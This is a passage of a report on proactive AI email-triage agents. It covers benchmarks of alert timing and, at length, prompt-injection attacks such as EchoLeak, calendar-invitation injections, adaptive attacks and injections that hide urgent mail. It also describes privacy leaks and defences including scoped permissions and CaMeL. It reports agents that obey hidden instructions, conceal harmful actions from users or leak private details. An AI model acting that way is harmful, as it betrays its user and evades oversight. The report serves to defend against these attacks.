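| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.0% | 12.8% | 78.2% | 18.2% |
| GPT-5 | 37.4% | 28.1% | 70.2% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.1% | 16.5% | 71.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 18.5% | 20.5% | 63.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 23.0% | 58.4% | 1.4% |
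| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 14.2% | 17.6% | 0.7% |

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4.5 Sonnet achieved the same share of goals, but Gemini made about 50% more proposals, so a busy person would surely prefer Claude. Neither was consistent. Claude succeeded in at least one of four attempts in 61% of the scenarios and in all four in only 18%, so in 43% of them it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. All these models now have successors, so the scores are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes agents make than to how often current products make them.

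PARE also shows that assistants can speak too early. An assistant might offer to schedule a meeting based on an email when the user has seen only the first line of the notification, though the user might have welcomed the same offer a minute later. Instead of accepting or refusing such a proposal, the simulated user often went to read the email first. This happened with 18% of Claude's proposals, 23% of GPT-5's and 75% of Gemma's. In most of these cases, the scenario ran out of turns before the user answered, so the acceptance rate partly depends on the ten-turn limit.

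The acceptance rate depends even more on which model plays the user. On a subset of 50 scenarios, GPT-5-mini and the small model Qwen 3 4B each accepted about 80% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals, but Claude accepted only about 50% when it played the user. Claude had the highest acceptance rate whichever model played the user, but the assistants' order by goals achieved changed, contrary to Nathani and colleagues' report that the relative order stayed the same. Claude led Gemini 3 Flash on goals achieved by 45.5% to 35% with GPT-5-mini as the user, while Gemini led by 44.5% to 36.5% with Qwen.

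PARE resembles triage more closely than KnowU-Bench does, because its assistant reads incoming messages and asks for approval before acting. But each scenario gives the user a goal that the assistant can help with, so PARE can't measure how often an agent would bother Petrie on a day when nothing needed her attention.

### Recordings of real people

The third benchmark, *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), uses real behaviour, drawn from more than 500 hours of screen recordings from volunteers, most of them students. Software took a screenshot every second and divided the recordings into 28,528 events, about a quarter of which involved an AI chatbot. The researchers treated turning to a chatbot as evidence that the person needed help at that moment. The agent sees the previous five minutes and predicts whether the person is about to ask for help, then what they will ask for.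 To make the test harder, the researchers chose comparison moments that looked similar but led to no request.

The results were poor. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest timing accuracy, at 64.4%. GPT-4o-mini recognised 96% of the moments when people sought help, but people were seeking help in only 53% of the moments it flagged.

Several of the six models did no better than an agent that always speaks up would. The reported scores imply that people sought help in half of the test moments, so such an agent would have perfect recall and 50% precision. Its F1 score, a standard average of precision and recall, would be 66.7%. The best F1 score among the six models was 71.3%.

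The same error rates would make most alerts wrong if help were rarely needed. DeepSeek flagged 81% of the moments when people sought help and, by the same arithmetic, about 52% of the others. If one moment in fifty called for help, as with Petrie's urgent messages, only about 3% of its alerts would be right. Ordinary life would include easier cases than these comparison moments, so the real figure would probably be higher, but it would have to rise a lot for the alerts to be useful. The models tested were also modest or ageing even in February.

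Tang and colleagues found that asking a model to reason step by step could drastically change its behaviour. DeepSeek's recall rose from 81% to 87%, while recall for the small model Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 94% to 17%. A developer who rewrites a prompt to improve an agent's reasoning may therefore unintentionally change its alert threshold.

Training on real recordings helped much more than training on synthetic examples. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had an accuracy of 57.3% before training, 62.1% after training on 741 synthetic examples, and 74.0% after training on the same number of real ones. A second model showed the same pattern. The real examples had an advantage because they came from the same group of people as the test, but an agent trained on invented users is still likely to lose accuracy when real people use it.

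The test still leaves out much of what a triage agent is for. It counts only the needs people noticed themselves. Petrie didn't know about the school closure, so she would never have asked a chatbot about it. The researchers also filtered out banking and medical apps, where important messages tend to arrive, for good privacy reasons.

### Separating the decision from the writing

Most of these agents use a large language model (LLM) both to decide whether to speak and to write what they say. In *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one desktop assistant whose LLM checks the user's activity every 15 seconds, which uses computing power even when the assistant stays silent. They instead used a much smaller model to decide whether to speak.

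Their model, first described in May, represents the user's activity as a graph. Each event, such as editing a file or visiting a page, is a point linked to the files, apps and pages involved and to the events before and after it. If someone edits the same script three times, all three events link to one point for that script, whereas a language model reading a written log would have to work out that the three mentions refer to the same file. The small model uses the graph to estimate the probability that the user needs help and to score the items that any help should concern. A language model receives the history and the scored items and writes a suggestion only if the probability reaches 0.5.

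Liu and colleagues compared nine ways of deciding whether to speak up, using an existing benchmark of desktop activity. They measured AUC, the chance that a method scores a random moment that needs help higher than a random moment that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. A graph model reached 0.738, and the best of three language models reached 0.668. The graph model took 11 milliseconds per event on a server. Language models that gave a yes-or-no answer took 40 or 79 milliseconds, and one that wrote a suggestion first took almost four seconds.

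So the answer to the title's question is "no", with some reservations. The language models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and a leading model might have beaten the graph model. The graph model's AUC of 0.738 means it put about one pair in four in the wrong order. Its probabilities were also poorly calibrated, with an average error of about 33 percentage points on the researchers' measure, so a designer couldn't use them directly in the alert threshold formula.

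Liu and colleagues then attached the graph model to 14 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average F1 score rose by 16.7 points, according to an automated judge. Better timing accounts for only a little of this gain, since the score fell by 3.2 points when the researchers let the language models write a suggestion at every event. It fell by 8.6 points when they kept the timing but replaced the relevant files and pages with random ones. Random items may mislead a model, so this second drop probably overstates the value of the relevant ones. Even so, choosing what the suggestion should be about seems to have mattered more than choosing when to make it.

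The separation could still be useful for triage. Duet checks accounts only every few hours, but a small, cheap model could check each message as it arrived. It would also score every message, including those it held back, so an auditor could sample the ones just below the threshold. The more capable model would never receive the messages the small one rejected, which is the same danger as with the early noise removal in Alibaba's software.

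### Scoring silence and dismissed alerts

Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, propose a way to score these decisions. They work at Google Labs and are concerned with agents that help software developers, and their May paper contains no measured results. At each decision point, human reviewers settle on the best of four actions: notify the developer, ask a question, draft some work or stay silent. The agent receives a score between 0 and 1. It gets full marks for the best action and partial marks for a reasonable alternative, and loses marks for a needless interruption, a missed opportunity, the wrong type of action or bad timing. The average over all T decision points is its Insight Decision Quality:

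IDQ = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_T) / T

In their example, the agent's best action changes over time. A payment provider announces that it will retire an old version of its software interface in two weeks. At first, the agent should stay silent, because the developer is dealing with an unrelated incident and nothing has failed. Later, the developer starts work on the checkout code, automatic tests begin to show warnings, and colleagues agree to make the change that week. The agent should then notify the developer and point to this evidence.

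If the agent had sent the alert during the incident and the developer had dismissed it, the dismissal wouldn't show that the alert was wrong. The deadline was real, and the developer may have been busy. People also dismiss alerts because they already know the news, or because the message doesn't explain why it matters. An agent that counted every dismissal as an error would learn to suppress the warning instead of waiting to send it. Acceptance doesn't prove that an alert was right either, since some people approve proposals without checking them.

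Bui and Evangelopoulos therefore propose that reviewers judge each decision using only the evidence available at the time. They would also record the messages the agent considered but withheld, and run it in "shadow mode", where it makes decisions without showing them to anyone. To test whether feedback helps, they would compare an agent that has learned from earlier responses with a frozen copy on the same later decisions. This comparison could expose the problem with learning from clicks, provided reviewers also examine what the agent withheld.

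The average score can also mislead. If reviewers scored Petrie's agent on all 200 of a day's messages, four of them urgent, it could score 98% by never alerting her, even if each miss scored zero. Bui and Evangelopoulos recommend sampling both possible alerts and quiet periods, but the proportion of each could change the average more than improving the agent would.

### Email triage proper

KnowU-Bench and PARE both include email apps, but they score how the agent responds to a situation, not how it handles an inbox. Neither they nor ProAgentBench measures whether an agent can put 50 messages in order of urgency, find a deadline in an attachment or write a summary without leaving out something important. Wiggins's test on 90 of his own messages was much smaller, but in this respect it was closer to a triage agent's job.

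These benchmarks offer a little indirect evidence about what happens as an inbox fills up. Nathani and colleagues added two, four or six irrelevant notifications a minute to PARE. Claude achieved about as many goals as before, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 achieved noticeably fewer. The share of proposals that the simulated user accepted hardly changed for any model, so someone who judged Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 by the quality of its proposals would have missed the decline.

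Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the logs in KnowU-Bench, adding about 25% more entries that had nothing to do with the user's habits. When three small models received the complete log, all of them scored higher with the irrelevant entries than without them, by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. The difference is more likely to be chance than a benefit of the added entries. The test was also mild, because an agent may have to search years of mail.

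A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could hide the same ten important messages among 50, 500 and 5,000 ordinary ones and count how many the agent raised each time. They could put some deadlines only in attachments, under a relaxed covering note, as in Petrie's contract. Before reading the agent's summaries, they could list the facts a reader needs, since omissions are hard to spot in a summary that reads well.

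### Costs, habits and rare events

When an agent fails to speak up in a simulation, nobody is harmed, and most of these scores don't weight errors by how serious they would be in real use. In KnowU-Bench, failing to check the weather counts as one failed task, and so would failing to pass on a warning about fraud. Researchers could weight the tasks by harm, but they would be guessing how much a stranger minds an interruption or how much a missed deadline would hurt her business. Nathani and colleagues suggest adding a banking app to PARE so that a wrong action would be more serious. This would test whether an agent is more careful when money is involved, although the money would be simulated.

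Simulated people also behave too regularly. The volunteers in ProAgentBench turned to chatbots in bursts separated by long gaps. Tang and colleagues measured this on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean more clustering, and found 0.79 for the volunteers but only 0.17 for a language model deciding at the same moments whether to ask for help. An agent tuned on simulated users could easily misjudge when a real person is open to an interruption. Starting from real data doesn't entirely avoid this problem. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) began with the logs of 90 phone users, then used language models to generate more users and behaviour. Its benchmark also tests whether an agent can predict what someone will do next, which is different from knowing whether they want to be interrupted.

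Nathani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users don't get tired or have moods, don't work on several tasks at once as people do, and don't differ in how much they trust the assistant. A simulated user can judge a tenth proposal as carefully as the first, so its acceptance rate can't reveal approval fatigue.

A test with few scenarios can miss rare failures. By the rule of three, an agent that passed all 143 PARE scenarios could still fail about 2% of similar ones, and no model came close to passing them all. More scenarios would reduce that uncertainty, but only for the kinds of event that somebody thought to include. To test for Petrie's miss, a researcher would first have to imagine a boiler failure reported in the third paragraph of a bulletin that Petrie never reads.

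## Security and privacy tests of data leaks

The simulated inboxes could include irrelevant messages, but none written to deceive the agent. A real inbox also receives mail from people who might try to deceive the agent to get information it holds.

A triage agent can leak that information because of an attack or through its own misjudgement. In an attack, an outsider's message gets the agent to disclose something, as the stranger's enquiry did with Joan Petrie's contract. But if Petrie herself asked the agent to move a site visit, it might misjudge what to share and explain in an email to the client that she had a hospital appointment, which it knew from her calendar. A filter for hidden instructions would not stop that email.

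### Why triage agents are exposed

Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which Fowler cites, is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A triage agent can't easily do without any of the three, because it has to read strangers' messages to find the urgent ones, needs the user's records to judge them and is much less useful if it can't reply.

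Removing an agent's permission to send email might not stop a leak. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that an agent can pass on data by loading an image or giving its user a link to click, because a web address can contain stolen text.

Telling a model to ignore instructions in the mail it reads doesn't reliably protect it, because the model doesn't respond the same way every time and an attacker can word an instruction in endless ways. An attacker who can send a hundred emails also needs only one to work. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade".

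Willison lists 17 cases since April 2023 in which researchers found this kind of weakness in products including ChatGPT, Slack and several assistants from Microsoft and Google. The companies fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left, so the model could no longer send the results anywhere, though it might still obey a stranger's instruction. People who connect their own tools to an agent may unknowingly open a new route that no company can close for them.

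### EchoLeak and the calendar invitations

One of Willison's cases, EchoLeak, was a flaw that researchers at Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's messages and files for relevant material and passes it to a language model. With one crafted email, an attacker could have slipped instructions into that material and made the model collect private data from the rest. Willison (2025) explained on his blog that attacks of this type make the model put the data into a web address. When a person or program opens the address, the attacker's server records the data.

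The researchers called EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to do anything in particular. Reddy and Gujral describe in *EchoLeak* how it got past several protections in turn, any of which might have stopped a simpler attack. These included Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and a feature that removes links.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft completed a fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw and that customers didn't need to do anything. EchoLeak therefore has no known victims, but this conclusion relies on Microsoft's statement.

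Two months after Aim Labs published its findings, another group showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) that a calendar invitation could do similar damage. They attacked assistants that run on Google's Gemini by sending the victim an email, a calendar event or a shared document. The attacker needed the victim's email address, a laptop, a graduate's level of skill and less than a day of preparation. The victim had to do something routine, such as asking the assistant to read their email. A triage agent checks email without being asked, so the attack would no longer depend on the victim doing this.

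*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes one of these demonstrations step by step. The researchers put the instruction in the title of a calendar invitation, where it had no effect until the user typed an everyday phrase. The assistant then opened a video call that streamed pictures of the victim. Because of the delay, the user would have had little reason to connect the call with the invitation. The researchers reported their findings to Google, which added protections. These demonstrations don't show that criminals have used the method, but *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools to use against AI agents.

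### How often attacks succeed

EchoLeak and the calendar attacks show that injection can work, but not how often. The security firm Gray Swan AI ran a public competition to measure this, with help from AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

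The agents took harmful actions more often than these figures suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also met the judges' standard for concealment. About a quarter of Opus 4.5's harmful attempts met it. If an agent forwards Petrie's contract to a stranger and honestly reports the mistake, she can warn the client, but the stranger still has the contract.

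The contestants also had advantages most attackers lack. They could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked for extra filters to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. But the average includes many clumsy attempts, and a determined attacker cares more about whether any attack works. Contestants found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

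Attacks on agents that used tools such as shopping, health and messaging services succeeded in 4.8% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for coding agents. A triage agent is more like the first group, so results from coding agents may understate its risk. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the coding scenarios were harder to attack because they came from real transcripts, which probably resemble what the models saw in safety training.

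Attackers are much more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. In an earlier Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would almost always have succeeded. The model must therefore have resisted some attacks consistently while remaining weak against others.

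### Results for 2026 models

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), a report published with the model, includes results for several newer models. One test used 1,130 attacks from a later round of the Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on several models. These attacks didn't change in response to the model under test. Another test, which Anthropic describes as adaptive, used attacks by professional testers in 129 browser environments.

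*BrowseSafe++* (October 2026) gave attackers more opportunity to adapt. It tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks. For each task, the attacker started with a fixed injection and revised it in response to the agent's behaviour, making up to 64 attempts.

| Test | Model | Attempts per task | Attacks adapted? | Chance that at least one attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan attacks, run by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | No | 2.0% |
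| Gray Swan attacks, run by Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | No | 20.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | Yes | 7.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Opus 5 | 10 | Yes | 8.5% |
| The same, with automatic checks | Claude Opus 5 | 10 | Yes | 0% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Claude Sonnet 5 | Up to 64 | Yes | 30.7% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | GPT-5.5 | Up to 64 | Yes | 65.2% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Up to 64 | Yes | 92.9% |

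The injections in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded on only 0.5% to 4% of tasks before revision. A company that tested its agent with only the original wording would have thought it almost secure. *IterInject* (2026) found the same pattern in four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Attacks succeeded in 86 of 248 cases against GLM-5.1 and 237 of 248 against DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Across the four models, only 19 of the 635 successes came from the original wording.

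Sonnet 5 did much worse in *BrowseSafe++* than in Anthropic's test. The tasks were different and the attackers had more attempts, but the attackers' goals may also have mattered. In *BrowseSafe++*, they succeeded on 8% of tasks when they tried to make Sonnet 5 change something in an application, which is close to Anthropic's figure, and on 41% when they only tried to change what it told the user. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 29% and 81%. The higher success rates are a concern for triage because much of a triage agent's work is telling its user what is in the mail.

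The table's result of zero successful attacks in 129 environments is impressive, but by the rule of three it is still consistent with a failure rate of about 2% in similar environments. The result also applies to Anthropic's own product with its strongest safeguards switched on, and Anthropic ran the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reflects the excitement about the result, but also reports that OpenAI admitted in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

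A large number of test attacks doesn't guarantee a thorough test. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers attacked a small model with two automated tools, then retrained it separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. New attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger set in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller set. The researchers think the tools kept rewording the same few tricks. Forty tasks is a small sample, but the pattern appeared in three of their four setups.

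Few of these tests involve email directly. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) comes closer with a set of legal tasks, in which injected text succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6, each running in its own maker's software. One of the most effective attacks changed the recipient of a confidential email and worked up to 88% of the time against the older GPT-5.2. A user could easily approve such an email because only the address is wrong. Attacks succeeded only 31% of the time against OSS-120B, an open model, partly because it overlooked the injected text. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect poor reading, which is a weakness in a triage agent.

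### Whether real attackers can adapt

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for a system that a company builds for its own staff, but weaker for a triage agent that anyone can subscribe to. An attacker could open an account, fill it with invented mail and test messages until one works, then send that message to other users.

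The strangers' agents would have different histories and settings, so some attacks would fail. But attacks written for one model often work on others. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in their final collection that had worked on Opus 4.5 and reran them on the other models, where they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. An attack with a low success rate can also compromise many people if it is sent widely. If a message worked on one inbox in 500, sending it to 100,000 people would compromise about 200 of them.

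### Leaks without an attacker

Most researchers judge whether an agent has shared too much using Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, sharing private information is wrong only when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. Whether sharing is proper depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared, such as a promise of confidence.

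*Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient would expect a doctor to see but not a bank's loan officer. What an agent may share also depends on the information itself. Petrie's agent may tell her accountant the price of a client's survey, but not that the client is selling the house because of a divorce. Labelling an email "private" doesn't settle such cases, because it may contain both facts. The agent has to understand what each person needs to know, which people rarely write down.

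*CI-Work* (2026) applies the theory to office agents. Each of its 125 scenarios normally contains four pieces of information that the recipient needs and four that the agent should withhold. The rate of privacy violations ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Agents leaked more when writing to someone senior than to someone junior, and generally less when writing to people outside the company.

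*Capable but Careless* (2026) tested 15 agents that operate a computer through its screen. Twelve leaked information in more than half of their scenarios, and six did so in more than 80%. Being good at the tasks did not reliably prevent leaks. Among the agents that completed more than three quarters of their tasks, the leak rate in the scenarios they attempted ranged from 14% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some agents also leaked information in tasks they did not complete.

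The newest models still make these mistakes. In an example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), an HR employee asks an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate, using material from Gmail and Google Docs. The agent includes sensitive details that the update didn't need. The paper found that agents protect obvious identifiers, such as credit card numbers, far better than contextual information, such as personal preferences. Software can recognise a card number by its format, but a sentence about a client's divorce has no distinctive format.

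These leak rates would be much lower for an ordinary day's mail. The researchers build each scenario so that the agent has something to leak, whereas most of Petrie's messages contain nothing that would embarrass anyone. In *CI-Work*, a language model also wrote much of the material and judged the results, and a real office might disagree with it about what counts as a leak. The risk also depends on the product. An agent that only sends Petrie a private briefing can't tell her clients anything, but one that posts updates in a shared channel, as Claude Tag does, has to consider everyone who can read the channel.

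An outsider can also exploit an agent's poor judgement without hiding any instructions. Someone could write to Petrie's agent as a prospective client and ask when she will be away and which other firms she works for. If the agent answered from her calendar, it would leak private information. A check for injected commands would probably let the message through, because clients routinely ask questions.

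### What caution costs

An agent that refuses every request leaks nothing but is useless, so a test that counts only leaks will favour agents that refuse too often. PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, therefore also scores how well the agent's final action meets the user's request, from 0 to 3. It then calculates an adjusted leak rate using only the responses that score 2 or 3, as *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

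*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) used PrivacyLens to test whether models leak less when instructed to reason about contextual integrity first. The models leaked less but also became less helpful. The adjusted leak rate also fell, so the improvement didn't come only from refusals and useless replies. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, and the size of the effect may have changed.

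*CI-Work* similarly found that agents that passed on more of the necessary information tended to leak more, with a correlation of about 0.4. That accounts for only about 16% of the variation, so an agent could still share what is needed and leak little. In *Capable but Careless*, only Opus 4.7 had both a high completion rate and a low leak rate.

If Petrie's agent is cautious, it might write an email so vague that the client writes back for an explanation. The agent could avoid both the leak and the vagueness by asking Petrie what it may say, but asking about every email would cause approval fatigue.

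### Attacks that cause misses

An attacker may want to hide information from Petrie rather than steal it. One scenario in the Gray Swan competition tests this. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the inbox contains a message about a contract deadline and a fake marketing email with a hidden instruction. Dziemian and colleagues show a successful attack in which the agent marks the deadline message as read, leaves it out of the summary and presents the rest as normal. They don't give a separate success rate for this scenario.

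Other tests suggest that attackers can cause misses. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes how an attacker who controls an email agent could delete important messages or make the agent show its user a falsified one. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.1 in an email setting achieved the "removal" goal 44% of the time, compared with 89% for stealing data. These percentages are rough because they look like four and eight successes out of nine. In *DTap*'s legal tasks, injected text made agents conceal documented conflicts of interest up to 87.5% of the time.

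A forced miss can be limited to one topic. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) includes a run in which an agent sorted 20 messages. The agent archived all eight messages on one topic, apparently billing complaints, and handled the other 12 correctly, flagging a security warning and a production incident as urgent. Anyone who saw only the messages it raised would have thought it was working well. A random sample of the archive would have exposed the problem quickly because so many of the archived messages were on that topic, but sampling would probably not expose an attack that hid a single message.

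A sender can hide a message without giving the agent an instruction. The note on Petrie's contract asked her to reply at her convenience, and that was enough for the agent to put the contract eighth in her briefing. The lawyer may just have been polite, but a supplier could write a similar note on purpose to hide a price increase. Researchers could test this by rewriting important messages in a casual tone, without changing the facts, and measuring how many more the agent misses.

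An attacker could also flood the agent with messages. Fraudsters already send people hundreds of junk emails to bury a warning from their bank. A triage agent might help by picking out the warning, unless the attacker makes the junk look urgent. If Petrie limits her agent to five alerts a day, five convincing fakes could use them all up. Without a limit, she would get the bank's warning among many false alarms and might well ignore it. Nathani and colleagues' test with extra notifications offers little guidance because those notifications were irrelevant, not designed to compete for attention.

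Security filters can also cause misses. The detection tool PromptGuard discards any email or document it flags, including the parts the user needs. Help Net Security reports that under one type of attack, an agent protected by this tool completed only 16% of its users' real tasks. If an attacker could add suspicious text to a shared document, the filter might keep the whole document from the agent. A filter that listed what it had removed would serve Petrie better.

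Adding the bank to her fixed rule for important senders would also protect her, because neither a flood of messages nor a hidden instruction can change how the rule works. The rule would have to verify that the bank really sent each message, or the attacker could use it to deliver the fake ones.

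## Technical tests of permissions, isolation and automatic checks

Limits on an agent's actions work best when software outside the agent enforces them, as with Petrie's fixed rule for important senders. If Petrie tells the agent never to send contracts to strangers, she relies on the model to obey. But if the software connecting the agent to her mailbox has no send function, the agent can't send a contract even if an attacker deceives it.

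OpenAI warns companies in *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. An agent with Petrie's own email login could do anything she can, including deleting ten years of mail.

### One day's permission for an inbox agent

Suppose Petrie gives her agent a scoped permission for Tuesday. The agent may read and label her mail, and it may write drafts to six people she has named but not send them. It may not delete anything, and the permission expires at midnight.

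| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read and label only | Unauthorised actions elsewhere, such as paying an invoice | The agent labels an urgent message as routine |
| Draft but not send | The leak of the contract to the stranger | The agent falsely reports that it sent a reply, or Petrie sends a bad draft unread |
| No deletion | The loss of the stranger's email, which is evidence of the attack | The agent leaves a message out of the briefing |
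| Named recipients only | A draft addressed to a stranger | A draft that tells a named client about Petrie's hospital appointment |
| Expiry after a day | Access next week by an agent she has forgotten | Misses on Wednesday, if she forgets to renew the permission |

In Gmail, archiving a message removes its inbox label, so an agent that can remove labels can also hide mail. Petrie should let the agent add labels but not remove them. The list of recipients is useful even for drafts. Petrie might overlook a changed address like the one in the *DTap* tests, but software can reliably compare an address with a list of six.

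Real products are often more permissive. According to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*, Anthropic's Claude asks by default before sending email from Gmail, but users can turn this off. Claude can archive or trash messages but can't permanently delete them. Petrie could recover a trashed message if she knew it was missing.

Few people will write new permissions for every task, so some systems write them automatically. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) describes Progent, which uses the user's request to determine the narrowest set of permissions for the task, then enforces them on the agent's later actions. This suits an agent that receives a separate request for each task, but a triage agent may have only a standing instruction such as "keep on top of my mail", which could cover almost any action.

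*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested permission limits, assuming that an attacker fully controls the model. Across 609 pairings of a task and an attack, 18 attacks (about 3%) succeeded despite the limits. Some of the other attacks would have failed even without the limits. In four of the 18, the software enforced the rules correctly, but the rules left out a combination of actions that they should have forbidden.

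### Why permissions can't prevent a miss

When Petrie's agent failed to pass on the school bulletin, it read a message and took no action. Any agent that triages mail must be allowed to do both, so limiting its permissions could not have prevented the miss. Preventing it would take a rule that requires an action, such as alerting Petrie within an hour of any message from the school.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) adds temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when, to a security design for agents. This lets the design's rules require that something eventually happens, which computer scientists call a liveness property. Such a rule could catch an agent that failed to send a required alert. But someone would still have to specify which messages require an alert, and "alert me to everything important" works as a rule only if the software can already recognise what is important.

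Tighter permissions can also cause an agent to miss important information. If Petrie blocked her agent from opening attachments for security, it could not find the deadline in the attached contract.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives designers a simpler test. As Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) sets it out, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection:

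- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. The Rule of Two resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers harmful changes such as deleting a message, even if no data leaves the account.

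Meta's example, Email-Bot, reads new mail, searches the user's existing mail and sends replies, so it has all three properties. Removing any of them makes a triage agent less useful, but Petrie would probably lose least by giving up the third. Limiting the agent to known senders wouldn't fully remove the first property, because a client might forward a stranger's text. OpenAI also gave up the third property for the proactive research mode in Dots. Petrie's Tuesday permission comes close to doing the same, because the labels and drafts it allows are minor changes.

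The rule covers only a single session, which is a weakness if the agent has a memory. An agent might read a stranger's email in a read-only session and save a note about it, then use the note in a later session where it can send mail. Each session would follow the rule, but the stranger's text could still influence what the agent sends. Designers would have to treat the agent's notes as untrusted too.

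Conffab's diagram labels any combination of two properties "Safe". That label is too strong for triage, because a hidden instruction could still make a read-only agent leave a deadline out of a briefing. Meta's rule is intended only to avoid the most serious consequences of prompt injection.

### How CaMeL keeps orders and data apart

Permissions limit the damage once an attacker has influenced the model. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and others published in 2025, tries to keep the attacker's text away from the model that chooses the actions. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the design with an example similar to this one: Petrie asks her agent to find the lawyer's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

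1. A privileged model reads Petrie's request but not her mail. It writes a short program to fetch the email, extract the address and send the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the text where the privileged model can't see it.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so it can't carry out an instruction hidden in the text.
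4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an email that anyone could have written.
5. Before sending, the interpreter checks Petrie's security policy. If she has listed the address as trusted, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it asks her.

Willison's original design lacked the labels and the policy check. An attacker couldn't add a step to the program but could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and the program would then send the message there.

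Willison values CaMeL because it doesn't depend on a model recognising attacks. His main concern is that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. He still has trouble thinking them through after two decades in application security, so Petrie is unlikely to do better.

### Security and usefulness in newer tests

The first tests of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in office work, banking, chat and travel. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than earlier defences, such as repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, and completed only somewhat fewer tasks.

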